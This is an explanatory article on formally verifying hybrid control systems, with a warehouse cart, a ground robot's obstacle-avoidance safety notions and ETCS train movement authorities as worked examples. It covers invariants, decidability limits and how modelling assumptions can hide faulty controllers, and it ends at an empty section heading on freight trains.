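# Hybrid systems control for safe autonomous machines: plant models, safety rules and the limits of the guarantee

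## How a machine and its safety rules are written as one model

The state of a hybrid system changes continuously, as differential equations describe, and also in jumps, when something makes a discrete decision. Nearly every computer-controlled machine is a hybrid system. A train's speed falls smoothly while the brakes are on, but the decision to brake comes from software that reads sensors, picks a command and waits for the next reading. Control engineers call the physical machine the plant and the software the controller. The environment is everything else that affects the machine but that the controller does not command, such as people, other vehicles and the weather.

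The theory of hybrid systems took shape in the early 1990s, between computer science and control engineering, and much of it aims at proof. A proof about a mathematical model of the machine and its software together covers every possible run, provided the model is right, whereas testing covers only the runs somebody thought to try. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the applications of one such proof method.

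### A cart with two modes

For example, a warehouse cart cruises down an aisle at 2 metres per second towards a stop line in front of a loading dock. The cart must not cross the line. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and its controller checks the distance to the line at least once every half second.

Three variables are enough to model the cart: its remaining distance d to the line, its speed v, and the time t since the last check. A prime marks a rate of change, so d′ = −v means the distance shrinks at the cart's speed.

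One way to write this down is a hybrid automaton. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, defines it as a graph whose nodes are control modes and whose arrows are switches between modes. Each mode has a flow condition (how the variables move) and a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in that mode. Each switch has a jump condition, which combines a guard (when the switch may happen) with any resets (which variables get new values). For the cart:

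| | Drive | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | d′ = −v, v′ = 0, t′ = 1 | d′ = −v, t′ = 1; v′ = −1 until the cart stands still, then v′ = 0 |
| Mode condition | t ≤ 0.5 | v ≥ 0 |
| Switches | if d > 3, stay in Drive and reset t to 0; if d ≤ 3, go to Brake | none |

A run starts in Drive with v = 2, t = 0 and more than 3 metres to go. After the cart stops, a worker restarts it, which begins a new run.

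Guards and mode conditions do different jobs. A guard only permits a switch. A mode condition compels one, because time cannot go on in a mode whose condition is about to fail. Henzinger's own example is a thermostat whose heater may come on once the room is below 19 degrees and must come on by the time it reaches 18. In the cart's case the controller may check early, but the condition t ≤ 0.5 rules out a check later than half a second after the last one. (Henzinger calls the mode condition an "invariant". The word has another meaning in proofs, which matters more below.)

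The continuous and discrete parts of the model meet at the 3-metre mark. *Supervisory Control of Hybrid Systems* (Koutsoukos, Antsaklis and colleagues, 2000) treats this meeting point as a separate component called the interface. The interface divides the plant's possible states into regions and sends the controller a symbol when the state crosses from one region to the next. The controller works only with symbols.

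The other common notation is a hybrid program, which looks like ordinary code except that differential equations count as statements. Platzer builds these programs from a handful of parts: assignments, tests, choices, sequences, repetition, and stretches of continuous motion. The cart becomes a loop with one control step followed by one stretch of motion:

```
( if (d > 3 or v = 0) then a := 0 else a := −1;
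  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0.5 }
)*
```

The star means "repeat any number of times". The part after the ampersand acts as the mode condition, so the motion can last any length of time, including none, as long as v ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0.5 stay true. The guide to KeYmaera, a prover for such programs, has an even shorter example, in which a point moves left at speed 4 if it is right of zero and right at speed 4 otherwise, for at most c time units per round. The tool proves without help that the point never gets further than 4c from zero. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the same layout for a much larger machine, a vehicle that follows waypoints. Its model repeats one control step followed by the vehicle's motion.

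### Plant data, assumptions and rules

The numbers and conditions in the cart's model come from three sources, and it is useful to distinguish them because they fail in different ways.

Plant data describe the machine. The braking rate of 1 metre per second per second follows from a mass and a brake force, say 300 kilograms and 300 newtons. If the same cart is loaded to 600 kilograms, the braking rate halves and the cart needs 4 metres instead of 2 to stop from cruising speed. In the worst case it starts braking with barely more than 2 metres left and stops almost 2 metres past the line, even though the software worked correctly. Plant data also include sensor error and reaction delay. If the distance reading can be off by 10 centimetres, the controller has to brake at a reading of 3.1 metres. Reaction delay accounts for 1 metre of the 3-metre threshold.

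An engineer can also treat a delay as the unknown to solve for. In a second example of Henzinger's, a train signals its approach 1,000 metres before a level crossing, the controller orders the gate down after some delay, and the gate takes 10 seconds to close. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres. At 50 metres per second, the top speed in the model, the train covers the first 990 metres in 19.8 seconds, which leaves 9.8 seconds for the controller's delay.

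Assumptions about the environment describe what the rest of the world may do. So far the cart has faced only a painted line, which does not move. If people can enter the aisle, the model needs some limit on where they can appear. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) point out in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* that such a limit is unavoidable, because no controller can guarantee safety if an obstacle can appear directly in front of a moving vehicle. The border between environment assumptions and plant data is not always sharp. Water on the floor is part of the environment, but it reduces the braking rate, which is plant data. The model can account for it in either place.

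The safety rule is the condition that the machine must never break, and it has several standard forms.

The cart's rule can be written as a forbidden region, the set of states with d < 0. *Safety Guarantees for Hybrid Systems* (Jungers and Athanasopoulos, 2020) likewise defines safety as never reaching a given set of unsafe states from a given set of initial states.

In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, the same rule is □(d ≥ 0), where the box means "always". Temporal logic is useful for rules that mention order or deadlines, such as "whenever a person enters the aisle, the cart stands still within three seconds". An engineer can often turn such a rule back into a region by adding a clock to the plant, a technique that Koutsoukos and colleagues also use. The clock starts when the person enters, and the forbidden states are those in which the clock is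 past three seconds, the person is still there and the cart is moving.

The rule d ≥ 0 must be strengthened to serve as an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true through every control step and every stretch of motion. A cart 10 centimetres from the line at full speed satisfies d ≥ 0 now but will break it in a twentieth of a second. The stronger condition v² ≤ 2d is an invariant. A cart that brakes at 1 metre per second per second needs v²/2 metres to stop, so this condition confines the cart to states in which it can still stop in time. The condition also implies d ≥ 0, because v² cannot be negative.

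All three forms concern only harm. A cart that brakes at once and never moves again satisfies the rule. Whether the machine can reach its goal is a separate property, called liveness, which needs its own specification and proof. The cart in the example starts to brake with between 2 and 3 metres left, so it stops at most a metre short of the dock.

### What a proof guarantees

Differential dynamic logic, the language that Platzer developed for hybrid programs, puts all of this into one formula. Selvaraj and colleagues give its general shape for a machine with a control loop:

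(init) → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*] (guarantee)

Here *env* is a step of the environment, *aux* is other on-board software such as an unverified driving program, *ctrl* is the control step, and *plant* is the motion. The square brackets mean "after every run of". The formula means that if the initial conditions hold, and the assumptions hold throughout, then no run of the model breaks the rule. The brackets refer only to the state in which a run ends, but this covers every moment of every run, because the motion may stop at any instant and so each moment is the end of some shorter run.

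The loop can repeat any number of times, so the formula covers infinitely many runs. An invariant reduces them to three finite checks. For the cart, let J be the condition that v is between 0 and 2 and v² ≤ 2d.

1. J holds at the start, where v² is 4 and 2d is more than 6.
2. If J holds before one round of the loop, it holds throughout that round. When d > 3 the cart keeps its speed for at most half a second and covers at most 1 metre, so more than 2 metres remain and 2d is still above 4. When the cart brakes, d shrinks at rate v while v²/2 shrinks at rate v as well, so the difference between them stays constant and J survives. A standing cart changes nothing.
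3. J implies the rule, d ≥ 0.

If J holds at the start and every round preserves it, it holds after any number of rounds. The braking part can be checked by comparing two rates of change, without solving a differential equation. Platzer's textbook example, a bouncing ball, works the same way, with a condition that relates the square of the ball's speed to its height.

The ball also shows how much a proof depends on its assumptions. The claim that a ball starting at height H never rises above H is false as first stated, because the ball may start with an upward push. Platzer adds the missing assumptions that the ball has no initial speed and that gravity pulls downwards. To keep the notation short, he also assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The claim can then be proved, but only for an idealized ball, since real balls lose speed when they bounce. When the real system does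 not fit the model, SoS-VO's *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* warns, "all bets are off." Platzer also points out that renaming the ball's input file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it again does not make any actual car safer.

Selvaraj and colleagues found that badly placed assumptions can let a faulty controller pass, a less obvious problem than a mismatch between model and machine. In the cart example, the stop line could be replaced by a worker on foot, with the environment picking a new distance d at the start of each round. The test v² ≤ 2d restricts that choice, and expresses the reasonable-looking assumption that nobody appears inside the stopping distance. If the controller can't brake at all, the cart can start a round 2 metres from the worker at full speed, which the test allows, and be 1 metre away half a second later without having hit anyone. When the next round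 begins, the test discards every run in which the worker is closer than 2 metres, including the one where he stands still. The only runs left are those in which he has moved back to at least 2 metres, so the formula is true and a prover will confirm it.

The weakness is in what the proof requires of each round. The brakeless cart passes with d ≥ 0 as the loop invariant. If the proof instead requires the state to satisfy J after the controller and the motion have run, before the environment acts again, the cart fails in the first round because 4 is greater than 2. Selvaraj and colleagues prove two theorems of this kind, which state how the assumptions and the invariant must be related to prevent a faulty controller from passing.

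Their other theorem deals with assumptions so tight that the controller never has anything to do. The crudest way to make this mistake with the cart is to write d ≥ 0 next to v ≥ 0 as a condition on the motion. Such a condition is correct for Platzer's ball because there is a floor. There is no wall at the stop line, and adding one to the model makes every controller safe in the model, including those that would let the real cart cross the line. These errors matter because the tool's output is the same whether or not the model contains them.

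### Checking a controller or computing one

The 3-metre threshold in the cart's program was given without a derivation, and the proof then confirmed it. This is verification, which checks whether a given controller keeps the rule. Synthesis instead computes a controller from the plant, the assumptions and the rule.

Jungers and Athanasopoulos relate verification and synthesis to the direction in which the computation runs. For verification, a tool can start from the initial states, add every state the system can reach from them in one step, and repeat. If the growing set never touches the forbidden region, the system is safe. For synthesis, the tool starts from all states outside the forbidden region and removes any state from which no command is certain to keep the machine within the remaining set, whatever the environment does. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The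 remaining states form the safe set, which also defines a controller that can choose, in each state, any command certain to keep the machine in the set. For the cart, the safe set is v² ≤ 2d, which determines the threshold. At cruising speed, the cart may drive on for another half second only if that leaves it at least 2 metres, so it needs at least 3 metres at the start of that half second.

Henzinger writes the verification and synthesis questions as logical formulas that differ in a single connective. A state is bad in the verification formula if *some* step from it leads towards an error, and in the synthesis formula only if *every* available command can lead towards one.

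### Why tools cannot always answer

The cart's invariant came from school physics. Safety checks can't be automated for every machine, because no program can take any hybrid automaton and any forbidden region and always work out whether the automaton can reach that region. This is true even for some very simple kinds of automata.

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examines when reachability is decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists which always ends with the right answer about what an automaton can reach. Reachability is decidable for automata whose only continuous variables are clocks, but adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters, because no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine will ever halt. The proof represents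 each counter as a clock reading, arranged for instance so that adding one to the counter halves the reading, which keeps the reading within a bounded range however large the counter grows. The automaton reaches a certain mode exactly when the machine halts, so a method that could decide whether it reaches that mode would also decide whether the machine halts.

They also identify a richer class that stays decidable. Each variable may change at any rate within a fixed interval, like a tank whose level falls by between 2 and 4 centimetres per second while a valve is open. But the automaton may never compare two such variables, and whenever a variable's interval changes, the variable must take a fresh value. Vehicles do not fit this class. The rate at which the cart's distance shrinks depends on another variable, its speed, and the distance does not take a fresh value when the brakes come on.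 In the level crossing example, the gate controller is a plain clock automaton, and so decidable, if the delay is known to be 5 seconds. If the tool has to find the delay, the model combines clocks with a symbolic constant, and Henzinger notes that this combination is undecidable in general.

The undecidability theorem rules out a method that works in every case, so each tool has some limitation. Individual cases can still be solved. The cart's proof took three steps, and the crossing's delay took one line of arithmetic.

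Some tools restrict the model to a class with good algorithms. Others accept a wider class, but their search may never finish. For example, HyTech, an early tool that Henzinger and colleagues describe, keeps adding reachable states until it reaches the forbidden region or finds no new states, and on some models neither happens.

A third approach, over-approximation, replaces the real motion with a simpler one that includes it. Henzinger's version splits the states into regions and uses only the lowest and highest rate of change in each. If the cart's braking is treated as one region, with a speed anywhere between 0 and 2 metres per second, the 2 seconds of braking give a bound of 4 metres on the stopping distance, twice the true figure. Two speed bands reduce the bound to 3 metres, and four reduce it to 2.5. The error is always on the safe side, but the method raises false alarms. However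 fine the bands, it can't confirm the 3-metre threshold, because that threshold has no slack. With four bands it can confirm a threshold of 3.5 metres, which makes the cart brake half a metre early. A related technique lays a grid over all the states, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Jungers and Athanasopoulos put the practical limit at three or four variables, and the cart already has three.

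The remaining option is to ask a person for the invariant. KeYmaera X, the current prover for differential dynamic logic, finds some invariants automatically and reduces each proof to questions of real arithmetic. These questions are decidable, but answering them can take doubly exponential time. Platzer acknowledges that computations then become infeasible, and someone who understands the design has to supply what the automation failed to find. Most of the machines people want to verify need this expert help.

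### Semi-closed and open environments

The proof for the cart among people depends on the assumption that nobody appears inside its stopping distance. The proof's value therefore depends on whether anyone can make that assumption true. A warehouse operator can partly do so by fencing the aisle, fitting each crossing with a gate that stops the carts when it opens, and training the staff. However, a visitor could still climb the fence, or a pallet could fall off a shelf.

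The term "semi-closed environment" has no standard definition. Here it means a place where an operator controls the layout, access and equipment, but not every person, fault or change in conditions. Warehouses fit this definition, and mines, ports and railway lines can too. In an open environment, nobody controls who or what the machine will meet. The public road is the standard example.

In both settings, engineers state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine is designed to work. For the cart, these might be a particular aisle, a dry floor and a total mass of up to 300 kilograms, and the operator can help enforce them by weighing the cart and mopping the floor. For a car, the domain might exclude snow, or speeds above 60 kilometres per hour, but it cannot exclude a child who runs out between parked vehicles. The model has to include the child, with some assumption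 about how close to the car the child appears and how fast the child runs, and a public road has no operator to enforce that assumption.

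## A ground robot that must not hit anything

The warehouse cart drove along a line towards a fixed mark. A robot that crosses a room also steers, and the obstacles can be anywhere and can move. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out what such a robot's controller has to check before it accelerates, and proved that the check is enough for several meanings of "must not hit".

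They start from the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method for steering mobile robots. The algorithm first discards every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle. From the rest, it picks the one that makes the most progress towards the goal. The safety proofs show that every command left after the first step is safe, so they hold however the algorithm chooses among them. These commands form a control envelope, the full range of commands that are safe in a given state, and the result also applies to any other planner whose commands stay inside it.

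### The robot and its three choices

The model treats the robot as a point and enlarges every obstacle by the robot's shape to compensate. The robot drives only forwards, along circular arcs, with a straight line counting as an arc of infinite radius. Its state consists of its position, speed v, direction and turning rate ω = v/r, where r is the arc's radius.

The controller sets the robot's acceleration, which lies between −b (full braking) and A (full throttle). The original algorithm assumes that speed can change instantly, which no vehicle with mass can do. Up to ε seconds may pass between decisions, to allow for sensing, computing and slow actuators. Without an upper limit on this delay, no controller would be safe, because it might never run. The proof keeps all these limits as symbols, so it covers both a slow vacuum cleaner and a fast delivery robot.

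In outline, the hybrid program for the robot is:

```
( ( a := −b
    ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0; ω := 0)
    ∪ (a := A; pick an arc and an obstacle; ?safe) );
  t := 0;
  { motion along the arc, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε }
)*
```

The sign ∪ means that the program may take any of the options, and a question mark introduces a test that discards the run if the test fails. Braking has no test in front of it, so the robot may brake at any time. If it is already stopped, it may stay where it is. It may take a new arc and accelerate only if the condition *safe* holds.

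The program picks an arbitrary obstacle, so the proof must hold for every obstacle, including the nearest. A real controller has to run the test against every obstacle its sensors report, or at least the nearest.

### Deriving the braking test

Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that a control choice is safe only if the states it can lead to later are also safe. The test must therefore cover the worst case, in which the robot heads straight for the obstacle, accelerates for the whole delay and only then brakes.

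During the delay the robot covers εv + Aε²/2. Its speed is then v + Aε, and from that speed it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Multiplying out the square gives v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv). The two distances add up to the test:

distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed. In the second term, the 1 accounts for the distance travelled during the delay, and A/b accounts for the extra braking distance needed because the robot has sped up.

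For example, suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s with A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. During the delay it covers 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 m/s. With brakes of 2 m/s² it needs another 1.10 metres to stop, so the obstacle must be more than about 1.31 metres away. With brakes of 1 m/s² the distance is 2.41 metres. The delay matters less than the braking strength here, but with the stronger brakes, a delay of half a second would increase the distance from 1.31 to 2.69 metres.

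"Distance" in the test means the larger of the two gaps between robot and obstacle, one along each axis of the map. This simplifies the arithmetic but makes the robot more cautious than necessary. An obstacle 1.8 metres away on the diagonal is 1.27 metres away along each axis, so the robot with the stronger brakes is not allowed to accelerate, even though it has enough room to do so safely. The test understates the straight-line distance by at most a factor of √2.

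### The invariant and the proof

The test itself is not an invariant. A robot that has just passed it may be closer to the obstacle and faster a tenth of a second later, and would then fail it. What stays true is the weaker condition

distance > v²/(2b)

which is the cart's invariant again, with a braking rate of b instead of 1. Braking and standing still preserve it for the same reasons as before. If the robot accelerates, the distance falls and the stopping distance rises until the delay is over, but at that moment the condition still holds, because the test demanded exactly this. The invariant also holds at the start, because the robot begins at rest and clear of every obstacle.

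The argument so far assumes that the robot drives in a straight line. A robot that has driven s metres along any curve is at most s metres from its starting point along either axis, so the distance required for a straight line is also enough for any arc. The proof must derive this from the equations of motion. Arcs normally involve sines and cosines, which would take the proof outside the arithmetic a tool can decide. Mitsch and colleagues avoid them by storing the direction as a pair of coordinates whose rates of change are simple products. They then compare rates of change, as with the braking cart, to prove that the robot never leaves a square whose size grows with the distance driven.

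The model also avoids the problem that Selvaraj and colleagues described, in which the environment's new choices hide a missing brake. The model picks a new obstacle only when the robot accelerates. A braking robot faces the same obstacle in every round, so if the brakes did nothing, the robot would eventually hit it and the proof would fail.

The proofs are in differential dynamic logic and were done with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. The claim has the form [robot] (distance > 0), where the square brackets again mean "after all runs". KeYmaera breaks such a formula down by following the structure of the program. To prove that a property holds after all runs of a choice between two programs, it is enough to prove it for each program, so each of the controller's options becomes a separate branch of the proof.

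Much of the human help goes into the arithmetic left over at the end of each branch. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, counted the effort for a proof about this robot. Their baseline took 868 steps, 139 of them done by hand. In 84 of those, the person only deleted irrelevant facts, such as the limit on acceleration in the branch about braking, which keeps the arithmetic small enough to finish. The baseline ran in 35 seconds, whereas the attempts to let KeYmaera finish automatically were still running after two hours, when the researchers stopped them.

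Trust in a proof of this length depends on the program that checks it. Platzer reports that the soundness of KeYmaera X depends on a core of under 2,000 lines of code, and that an error elsewhere in the prover can make a proof fail but can't make a false claim pass. The arithmetic is a partial exception, because KeYmaera X uses outside solvers for it and in practice can independently check their answers only for problems of medium complexity.

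### Four meanings of "safe"

If obstacles move, no controller can guarantee that there will never be a collision, because somebody can always walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore distinguish four notions of safety, which differ in what the robot must do and what is assumed about obstacles. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer had already studied two of them, passive and passive friendly safety, in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*.

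The last column of the table gives the distance at which the example robot may still accelerate. The robot is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², and obstacles move at up to 1 m/s. For passive friendly safety, the obstacle is a person pushing a heavy trolley, who reacts within half a second and then slows down at 0.5 m/s².

| Notion | What the robot must do | What it assumes about obstacles | Distance |
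|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Never touch an obstacle | They never move | 1.31 m |
| Passive | Never touch an obstacle while driving | A top speed | 2.46 m |
| Passive friendly | The same, and leave obstacles room to stop | A top speed, a minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time | 3.96 m |
| Passive orientation | Never touch an obstacle that it could see while driving, and be able to stop within the area it sees | A top speed, and that obstacles out of sight keep clear of it | 2.46 m to visible obstacles |

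For passive safety, the test includes an extra term for the obstacle's movement. The robot needs up to ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds to stop, and in that time an obstacle with top speed V can get closer by V times the stopping time. In the example, the stopping time is up to 1.15 seconds and the obstacle can get up to 1.15 metres closer. Apart from the top speed, the model doesn't restrict how obstacles move. They can turn on the spot or chase the robot, and in one version of the proof they can also change course at any moment between two of the robot's decisions.

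Passive safety has a serious gap because its rule, "if v is not zero, then the distance is above zero", places no limits on the robot once it stands still. Suppose the robot crosses the path of the trolley, brakes, and stops one metre in front of it. The person covers half a metre before reacting and needs another metre to stop, so the trolley hits the robot whatever the person does. The robot has kept its rule because it was standing still at impact, even though stopping there made the collision unavoidable.

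Passive friendly safety closes this gap by adding the obstacle's stopping distance, V²/(2b₀) + τV, to the test, where b₀ is the obstacle's braking rate and τ its reaction time. For the trolley that is 1.5 metres. Expressing the requirement takes the logic's second operator, the angle brackets. The formula ⟨obstacle⟩ P means that P is true after *some* run of the obstacle's program. With both operators, the requirement is that after all runs of the robot, if it has stopped, there is some run of the obstacle in which the obstacle also stops and the two have not touched. The proof shows only that braking would work, and if the person doesn't try, the definition places the responsibility on the person.

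Passive orientation safety is for robots that can't see all around. Under plain passive safety, a robot with somebody close behind it would have to stop, even if its best move were to drive away. Mitsch and colleagues limit the robot's responsibility to what it can see, and require it to be able to stop before its path leaves its field of view, because an obstacle may be just outside. On a curve this can be the stricter condition. If the field of view is 60 degrees and the curve has a radius of 2 metres, the path leaves the visible area after 2.09 metres. The robot with the stronger brakes can take this curve at 2 m/s, since it needs 1.31 metres to stop, but the one with the weaker brakes can't. Passive orientation safety suits places with lanes, where others can tell which way a robot is facing and where it will go. It also divides responsibility, as traffic rules do in much more detail.

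### Imperfect sensors and brakes

These models assume that the controller has exact values for the robot's position, speed and braking ability. Mitsch and colleagues drop each assumption in turn and prove passive safety again with a modified test.

If the measured position can be off by up to Δₚ, the test adds Δₚ to the required distance. If the measured speed can be off by up to Δᵥ, the test replaces v with the measured speed plus Δᵥ. For the brakes and the motor, a factor between a known minimum Δₐ and 1 scales down whatever the controller commands, and this factor can change from one round to the next. The worst case is a robot that accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch, so the test keeps A but replaces b with bΔₐ.

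In the passive example, a position error of 10 centimetres adds 10 centimetres to the distance of 2.46 metres, and a speed error of 0.1 m/s adds 17 centimetres. If the floor can halve the braking rate from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s², the distance rises to 4.61 metres. Doubt about the brakes therefore adds much more distance than modest sensor errors do.

The proof for speed error relies on an extra assumption. The controller may stay stopped only if the speed is zero, and the model lets it test the true speed for this instead of the measured one. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should know when it has come to a stop, which is plausible for wheels with encoders.

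The proof also needs a hard limit on each of the three errors, and real sensors rarely come with one. The limit can be any number, including one taken from statistics, but a statistical limit makes the guarantee probabilistic. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of setting the obstacles' top speed two standard deviations above the mean. If walking speeds follow a normal distribution, about one person in 44 walks faster than that, and the proof does not cover the robot's behaviour towards that person. A monitor can at least check during operation whether obstacles stay within the limit.

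### The price in speed

Every allowance for the worst case slows the robot down. Mitsch and colleagues calculate how fast it may go with 1.25 metres of clearance, as in a corridor, and with 0.25 metres, as in a doorway. Their calculations assume different top speeds for moving obstacles.

| A and b (m/s²) | ε (s) | Corridor, nothing moves | Doorway, nothing moves | Obstacle speed V | Corridor, moving obstacles | Doorway, moving obstacles |
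|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.48 m/s | 0.61 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.09 m/s | 0.47 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.85 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 2 m/s | 0.61 m/s | 0 |

The robot in the bottom row has the best brakes of the three, but it can't get through the doorway if something might be moving there at 2 m/s. Even from a standstill, it would need 0.42 metres of clearance. For the robot in the first row, doubling the braking rate b raises its speed in the static corridor from 1.48 to 2.08 m/s. Doubling the motor's acceleration A instead lowers it to 1.43 m/s, because the test always assumes full throttle.

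Some of this caution comes from the simplicity of the test, and Mitsch and colleagues remove it in refined versions, each with its own proof. One version uses the robot's intended acceleration in the test. At 2 m/s, the example robot with the stronger brakes may then hold its speed until it is 1.20 metres from a fixed obstacle, whereas the simple test would make it brake fully from 1.31 metres.

Another version uses a refined test that takes the robot's path into account. The simple test treats a wall beside the robot like a wall in front of it, and a robot driving in a tight circle like one driving straight ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives at speed 4 around a circle of radius 1/π (about 0.32). Over a delay of one time unit, the simple test reserves a distance of 4, though the robot never gets further than 0.64 from its starting point. The refined test accepts an arc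 if the obstacle can't reach the arc's circle before the robot stops.

A third refinement gives every obstacle its own top speed, so that a wall no longer counts as something that might run.

These refinements do not make the worst case less severe. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and has to allow for somebody running at 5 m/s, it needs about 7 metres of clearance. A stationary robot could not set off while such a person was within 76 centimetres, so it might hardly move in a busy lobby.

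### Why arrival needs cooperative obstacles

A robot that hardly moves satisfies every safety rule above. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove liveness, starting with an empty straight lane where the robot has to stop within a small region around a waypoint. They prove that some run enters the region and that no run leaves it at the far end. Both claims hold if the region is wider than V₉ε + V₉²/(2b), where V₉ is the speed of approach. At half a metre per second, with ε = 0.1 s and brakes of 2 m/s², this comes to about 11 centimetres. If the region is narrower, the robot might be unable to set off without overshooting.

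Proving that the robot arrives in "some run" is a weak guarantee, since it allows other runs in which the robot delays forever. To prove that the robot always arrives before a deadline, Mitsch and colleagues have to change the controller. The safety proofs rely on the controller being free to brake at any time, but the controller with a deadline must accelerate whenever it can do so without overshooting. This causes no problem on an empty lane. With people around, the deadline conflicts with safety, because somebody may step into the lane at any moment and make braking necessary.

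The second scenario is a crossing, where the robot and one obstacle approach on different roads. If the obstacle could do anything, as in the safety proofs, the robot might never get across. The obstacle could park in the middle, or block each new path as soon as the robot finds it. The proofs that the robot gets across therefore assume that the obstacle always moves at or above some minimum speed and never turns back.

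With these assumptions, the robot can meet a deadline. If the obstacle is 6 metres from the crossing point and never moves slower than 0.5 m/s, it reaches that point within 12 seconds. A robot waiting 2 metres short of the point, with an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s, then needs up to 2.1 seconds to get past it. But the deadline depends almost entirely on the obstacle's minimum speed. At 0.05 m/s the wait is two minutes, and as the minimum speed approaches zero, the deadline grows without limit.

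The safety proofs therefore rest on a more reliable assumption than the liveness proofs. Passive safety requires an upper limit on people's speed, which human bodies provide. Liveness at the crossing requires a lower limit, but people may stop in doorways to talk, turn round because they have forgotten something, or step in front of a robot to see what it will do. An operator can make these delays rarer by asking staff to keep the doorways clear, but can't rule them out.

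For a robot that moves among people, we can realistically expect a proof that it will not drive into anyone and a record of trials in which it usually reached its destination. Mitsch and colleagues consider this "often sufficient for practical purposes". It is probably enough for a delivery robot, where a late arrival wastes some time. It is less satisfactory for a machine that people depend on to arrive, such as one bringing medicine to a ward.

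## Trains: a controlled track and a known braking distance

A train is easier to model than a robot in a corridor. It can't steer, so its position is a single number, the distance along the track. The railway operator knows the gradients and curves, decides which trains enter the line, and gives each one a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a certain point. Beyond that point there may be another train, an open gate or a tunnel with a speed limit.

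The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a standard for issuing and enforcing these authorities. At level 3, a trackside computer called the radio block controller calculates them from current traffic and sends them to trains by radio. When Platzer and Quesel (2009) studied the system in *European Train Control System*, level 3 was due to replace all earlier trackside safety measures, so safety would depend heavily on the authorities being correct.

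Authorities also make the proof much smaller. If every train stays inside its own authority and no two authorities overlap, no two trains can collide. So however many trains are on the line, it is enough to prove that one train obeys the radio block controller and, separately, that the controller never gives the same piece of track to two trains.

### Three constraints missing from the specification

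In Platzer and Quesel's model, an authority consists of an end point e, a speed limit d that applies from e on, and a recommended speed for the track before e. The safety rule is that the train's speed v must be at most d once its position p has reached e. An order to stop is an authority with d = 0. Briefly going slightly over the recommended speed does not break the rule.

In each round of the hybrid program, either the train or the radio block controller acts. The train sets its acceleration anywhere between −b (full braking) and A, but may not speed up when above the recommended speed. It must brake fully if it has received an emergency message or if the distance to e is at most SB ("start braking"). It then moves for up to ε seconds. The radio block controller either sends an emergency message or replaces the authority with a new one. The two can act in any order, so the model covers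 every moment at which a message might arrive.

Platzer and Quesel took this skeleton from the official specification. It is unsafe because it does not limit the authorities that the radio block controller may send and gives no value for SB. Platzer and Quesel found three constraints that make it safe, none of which the specification states.

The train must always be able to comply with its authority:

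v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p)

When d = 0, this is the same braking-distance condition that applies to the cart and the robot. A train travelling at 50 m/s (180 km/h) and braking at 0.5 m/s² needs 2,500 metres to stop, or 2,100 metres to slow to 20 m/s.

The radio block controller may replace an old authority (e₀, d₀) with a new one only if

d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀)

This condition contains neither the train's position nor its speed. Radio messages can arrive late or not at all, so the radio block controller can't rely on having either. It has to allow for a train that is just about to pass the old end point at the old speed limit. If the old authority allowed 20 m/s from kilometre 10 onwards, the new one can set a full stop no earlier than kilometre 10.4. Once a train is authorised to run up to a stopping point, the controller can't move that point closer.

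The last constraint fixes the braking point:

SB ≥ (v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

This is the robot's test with a target speed added. If the example train can accelerate at 0.25 m/s² and its controller reacts within 2 seconds, it has to start braking 2,651 metres before a stop, about 151 metres more than its braking distance.

All three constraints are exact. If the train's state or its braking point violates one of them, the model has a run in which the train breaks the safety rule. If a new authority violates the second constraint, the model also has such a run, provided messages can get lost. A better controller therefore couldn't relax the constraints. The result concerns a simplified model, though, and does not show that any manufacturer's onboard software lacks these margins.

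With the constraints added, Platzer and Quesel proved in KeYmaera that the train always stays within its movement authority. They also proved that it can reach any point on the line in some run, provided that the trains ahead move on and the radio block controller extends the authority. This is a much safer assumption than the pedestrian cooperation needed in the robot's liveness proofs, because the railway runs the trains and equipment itself.

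They then made the model more realistic. Real trains often hold their speed with a proportional-integral controller, which reacts to the current speed error and the sum of past errors. The proof carries over because the model already allows any acceleration such a controller can choose. It also carries over if wind and friction change the acceleration by a bounded amount. If that amount is 0.1 m/s², the example train may brake at only 0.4 m/s² and need 3,125 metres to stop.

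### Freight trains with air brakes

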